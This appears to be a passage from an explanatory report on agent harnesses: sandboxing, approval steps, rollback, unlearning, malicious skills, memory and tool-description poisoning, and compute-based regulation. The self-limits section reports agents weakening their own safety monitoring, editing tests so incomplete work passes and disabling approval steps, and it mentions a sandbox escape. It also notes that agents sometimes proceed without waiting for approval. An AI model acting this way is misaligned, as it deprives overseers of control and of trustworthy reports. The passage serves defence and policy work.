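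Isolation keeps the agent's code inside a sandbox. Red Hat's *Beyond container boundaries* describes one, OpenShell, in which the Linux kernel restricts the agent's access to files, system operations and the network. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger and the model follows it, the kernel blocks the attempt without relying on the agent's own code. Red Hat sells software for running agents, and its description is not an independent test.

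Gertler and colleagues point out that permissions and isolation can fail separately. An agent in a sound sandbox can still delete the files it was supposed to edit if its permissions allow it. A strict approval rule cannot contain a program that has already escaped its sandbox. If a product description mentions only a "security layer", a buyer can't tell which of these failures to worry about.

With an approval step, the harness pauses before certain actions and waits for a person to approve them. In an example from Gertler and colleagues, a research agent can search and read freely but has to ask before it signs in to a website, uploads a file or submits a form. The harness has to impose the pause because, as Liu reports, agents told to write a plan and wait for approval sometimes write the plan and carry straight on.

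Approving a skill gives users little control if they don't know what they are approving. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "consent gap" between what users think they have accepted and what a skill can do. Once a user approves a skill, it may be able to read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. The paper cites a demonstration in which a skill advertised as an image converter could install ransomware.

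If an agent asks for approval before every action, people tire of the requests and stop reading them. Developers can instead require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse. Liu also recommends firm rules for risky sequences of actions. For example, a harness could block any payment the agent attempts immediately after reading an email from outside the company.

### Deleting and rolling back

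Some mistakes get past every check, and people then need to restore an earlier state. If an outdated price note misleads the support agent, staff can delete the note. If someone edits the refund skill and the agent starts refusing valid claims, staff can restore yesterday's version of the file.

Deleting a note does not always remove the information. The harness may have copied it into a summary, a search index, a backup or a skill, and a session already running may still have it in context. Staff can find these copies much more easily if the harness records where each artefact came from. The fact may also be stored in the model's weights from training, in which case the agent can still produce it without the note.

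Removing a fact from the weights is much harder. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without the texts that contained the fact, which can cost about as much as the original training. Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, train the existing model further until it stops stating the fact.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested unlearning methods in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They suppressed a set of facts in a model, then retrained it on some of them. Its accuracy on the rest, which it could not have guessed from the retrained facts, returned to 88% of the original level. Unlearning had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them. By contrast, prompting or retraining cannot recover a note stored outside the model once every copy is deleted.

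A developer can also restore an earlier version of the weights, as with a file, but this undoes everything the model has learned since then, not just the one unwanted change.

Restoring a file does not undo what the agent did while the file was wrong, and a refund that has reached the customer's bank is hard to recover. Liu therefore wants every action that changes something to be interruptible, resumable and, where possible, reversible. For instance, a company could hold each refund for an hour before sending it. If an operator stops the agent after 25 of 50 refunds, the restarted agent must not pay the first 25 again. The payment service can ensure this by giving each refund its own number and ignoring repeats.

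### Tampered skills, memories and tool descriptions

If staff can change an agent's behaviour by editing a file, so can an attacker. Several research teams have measured how often skills in public collections are unsafe. Their results range from under 1% to over 90%, mainly because the teams count different things.

Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 31,132 skills from two marketplaces and found at least one weakness in 26.1%. On skills labelled by hand, 86.7% of the scanner's alarms were correct, and it found 82.5% of the real weaknesses. If those rates hold for the whole collection, the true share is 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825, or about 27%. However, the researchers also counted ordinary carelessness as a weakness, such as not specifying a software package's version. Only 5.2% of the skills contained patterns they considered strong signs of malice or an immediate danger.

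A scanner of this kind cannot determine whether suspicious code does harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, started with 98,380 skills, of which 4,287 matched a suspicious pattern. They ran these in isolated environments containing fake passwords and recorded what happened. In these tests, 762 skills did something suspicious. The researchers then reviewed the records and code by hand and confirmed 157 skills as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection. The marketplaces removed all 157, more than half of which came from a single attacker.

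The true number is probably higher, because each run lasted at most a minute and the researchers ran only skills that matched a pattern. Even at 0.16%, an agent with 50 randomly chosen skills would have about an 8% chance of having at least one malicious skill. Users don't choose skills at random, but a skill's popularity is a poor indicator of its safety.

Guo, Chen and colleagues had a model audit the 2,500 most-downloaded skills on the marketplace ClawHub. The model found nothing wrong with 9.9%, passed 59.8% with minor findings and marked 30.4% for review. The share marked for review was much the same for the most popular skills as for the less popular ones. The paper's statement that over 90% of popular skills failed a rigorous audit is misleading, because it counts the majority that passed with minor findings as failures.

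The verdict also depends on which model audits the skills. When eight models audited the same 20 skills, Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nine for review and GPT-5.2-Codex marked one.

Many warnings about malicious skills turn out to be false when the skill is checked against the project it belongs to. The marketplaces' own scanners flag 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on Skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) examined 2,887 pairs of a flagged skill and its GitHub project to see whether the skill's behaviour made sense for that project. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. That percentage is a share of flagged skills, not of all skills, and a careful attacker could write a project description to match a malicious skill.

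Holzbauer and colleagues also found that marketplaces listed 121 skills from seven abandoned projects whose addresses a stranger could take over. One of these skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. A skill that was safe when a user checked it can therefore become unsafe later.

Together, the audits suggest that carelessly written skills are common and malicious ones are rare. One malicious skill can still do serious damage, because skills usually run with all of the user's permissions.

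Models often obey malicious artefacts. Guo, Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark of attacks through skill files in which up to 80% succeeded. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted false memories in three kinds of agent and reports an average success rate of at least 80%, with the false records making up less than 0.1% of the memory store. *MCPTox* (2025) tested forged tool descriptions on 20 agents, and one based on OpenAI's o1-mini followed them in 72.8% of cases. These figures measure how vulnerable agents are to deliberate attacks, not how often attacks occur, and many of the models tested are now old.

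A study that Guo, Chen and colleagues cite examined 10,240 MCP servers and found that about 13% could perform high-risk operations missing from their documentation. Many of these omissions are probably careless rather than deliberate, but either kind would mislead a user who relied on the documentation.

Skills that are safe individually can also be dangerous together. One might return text from the web without checking it, and another might run whatever text it receives as a command. Guo, Chen and colleagues found 499 popular skills with at least one risk of this kind and drew a network that linked any two with the same type of risk. All 499 were connected, but a link does not mean anyone had made the pair work as an attack.

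A harness can protect skills and tool descriptions by storing a fingerprint of each one a person approves, then asking for approval again if the content changes. Memories are harder to protect because they are supposed to change. Liu suggests logging the source of everything an agent writes to memory and regularly comparing the store with a trusted reference. Enforced limits also help, because a sandbox that blocks access to passwords still blocks it when a false memory leads the model to look for them.

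### When an agent can change its own limits

An external limit works only if the agent cannot change it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. Coding agents are especially likely to be able to change their own limits, because their work requires editing files, and their instructions, tests and settings are often ordinary files.

Gertler and colleagues give the example of an agent that edits a test so that it accepts incomplete work, then gives a new tool permission to write files, then turns off the approval step for that tool. Each edit could pass for a routine improvement, but by the end the agent has more power and weaker checks. A reviewer who looked only at the latest edit would miss this, so someone has to compare the current configuration with the one that people originally approved.

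Harnesses that revise themselves make such edits routine. The search keeps changes that raise the pass rate, so it could remove a safeguard such as a pause for approval, which can easily lower that rate. The revised agent may also be far more capable than the one people tested. In *Self-Harness*, the largest gain was on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, where the model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% with no change to its weights.

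Developers can reduce the problem by dividing the harness in two. The agent may edit its notes, skills and choice of tools, but the permission rules, monitoring and tests of its edits run under a separate account that the agent cannot use. Shaket (2026), in *Agent harness engineering*, argues for a similar division in which abilities move into the model while infrastructure enforces permissions and isolation.

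Separation works only if the barrier between the two parts holds, and the escape in OpenAI's July tests showed that it can fail. Developers therefore have to test the barrier against agents that are trying to get past it, and test it again when they install a stronger model.

### Measuring ability added after training

Some government rules single out AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. A harness can add ability with little or no training, so these rules may not account for it.

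Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a way to compare the two. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation *C* does better on a benchmark after someone adds a tool. *C*′ is the amount of training computation that would have produced the same score without the tool. The compute-equivalent gain is then:

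compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

A gain of 5 means that the tool helped as much on that benchmark as five times more training would have.

One of their examples is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-weight model that was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It scored higher than GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore more than 20. Training it to use the tools took about 0.1% of the computation used to train the original model.

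The table gives some of their other estimates.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing out reasoning step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that searches among possible solutions | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times higher |
| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a trained checker | Over 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

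These estimates are out of date, because they describe models from 2023 and earlier. They were also rough at the time, since Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and most of their figures are lower bounds for a single type of task. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic, whereas extra training usually improves a model across many tasks. Multiplying the gains from several techniques could also overstate their combined effect, because the gains may overlap.

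Epoch AI's newer estimate, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), compared models trained to reason at length with similar models that were not. It found a gain of around 10, with individual estimates between 1 and 100. For Anthropic's models, about half of this came from the training and half from letting the model write more before answering. Because the estimate covers a training method and longer answers, it is only weak evidence about harnesses.

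Newer work on harnesses mostly reports scores and prices instead. The makers of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 checked a harness that the company Poetiq had released publicly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per task from $0.81 to $31. To convert such a result into a compute-equivalent gain, researchers need to know how much computation went into a series of comparable models. Epoch AI lacked those figures for Google's Gemini models, so it could not make its estimate for them.

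In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), various models built harnesses for the small GPT-5.4-mini, and all of them improved its accuracy. Many of the resulting agents scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4 did without a harness. In practice the larger model would usually have a harness too, so this comparison makes the small model look more competitive than it is.

### Rules that count training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce those risks. Suppose a model took 4 × 10^24 operations to train. With a harness whose compute-equivalent gain is 5 on some dangerous task, it would perform that task like a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, but it would still fall below the threshold because the law counts only the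 operations used in training.

*Beyond Training* (2026) found that existing thresholds of this kind all count the computation used in training, but none counts the computation spent when people use a model. It cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a highly capable model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, enlarging a model, and spending more computation on each answer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises the same concern about searching for documents and choosing the best of several answers, both of which a harness can do.

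These methods cost less than training a model. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million. Fine-tuning at 0.1% of that would cost $50,000, and copying a published harness costs nothing, so many more people can add abilities to a model than can train one. Running the result may be expensive, as with the $31 tasks, but someone who wants to complete one dangerous task may be willing to pay.

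Harnesses also weaken safety tests, because a model that cannot do something dangerous in one harness may be able to in a better one. METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, treats its results as lower bounds for this reason. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* notes that METR spent two to three weeks of an engineer's time adjusting harnesses for two of the models it tested, and less on the rest. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that giving models more tokens helped a lot on some benchmarks and little on others. Its researchers caution that a small gain in their set-up doesn't rule out a larger one with different tools.

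Davidson and colleagues propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. A developer would need to estimate how much later harnesses might add to the model's ability. That is difficult because the gain varies by task. A better harness can add almost nothing on ordinary bug fixes but more than 40 points on AppWorld.

EU rules take some account of harnesses. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the criteria in the Act include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025. For models with systemic risk, the code asks developers to test with tools and harnesses that match the expected use, and to draw out at least as much capability as a realistic attacker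 could. It also asks them to update their risk report when a change such as access to new tools materially affects what the model can do.

These duties fall mainly on the model's developer. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Writing a harness uses no training computation, so a company could greatly increase a model's abilities without reaching that threshold.

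The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, such as choosing job applicants, rather than on how much computation was used to train it. A harness is part of such a system. Gertler and colleagues note that the system's documentation must describe how its components fit together and any changes planned in advance. A general-purpose coding agent with no high-risk use could fall outside these rules.

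Training thresholds are still useful because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, and a threshold is a simple way to identify them. *Beyond Training* recommends keeping thresholds as a first screen and adding separate rules for models in use. A company that runs its model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, whatever harness the customer uses, but it can no longer do this once it publishes the weights.

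### Approving the harness as well as the model

Liu's July 2026 report proposes separate approvals for the model, the harness configuration and the application. A public agency might approve a model for general use but not a harness that lets it send messages or write to a database. An approval of the model alone would allow both actions.

Tests would cover the model and harness together. Liu supports this with a benchmark in which GPT-5.4 scored 48.4% in Claude Code and 56.8% in Codex. Approval would also depend on risk, so an agent that only reads internal documents would need much lighter checks than one that handles personal data.

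In one of Liu's examples, a humanitarian agency uses an agent to sort requests for help in several languages. The harness lets the agent read approved sources and write only to a structured case file, with no general internet access. Two people must approve any change to a person's right to assistance. If the agent reaches its step limit before finishing a case, the case goes to a staff member. The agency could keep all these limits when it changes the model.

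Liu would treat skills, MCP servers and plug-ins like other third-party software. Each would be reviewed, have its origin and version recorded and, where feasible, be digitally signed. Sensitive systems would install them only from an approved collection. The audits of public skills support this approach, but they also show that reviews that rely on one scanner or one model can produce many false alarms or miss real problems.

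Liu also wants buyers to consider whether they can stop, inspect and replace an agent, even if that means choosing one with a slightly lower benchmark score. Institutions without strong software teams may find this hard to judge, so the report calls for open harnesses they could examine and adapt.

Liu did not test whether separate approvals prevent harm. The main practical difficulty is that harnesses change too often for any regulator to repeat a full set of tests for every new version. An approval would have to specify which changes are minor. For example, a spelling correction in a skill file could go ahead at once, but giving the agent a new tool or removing an approval step would require new tests.
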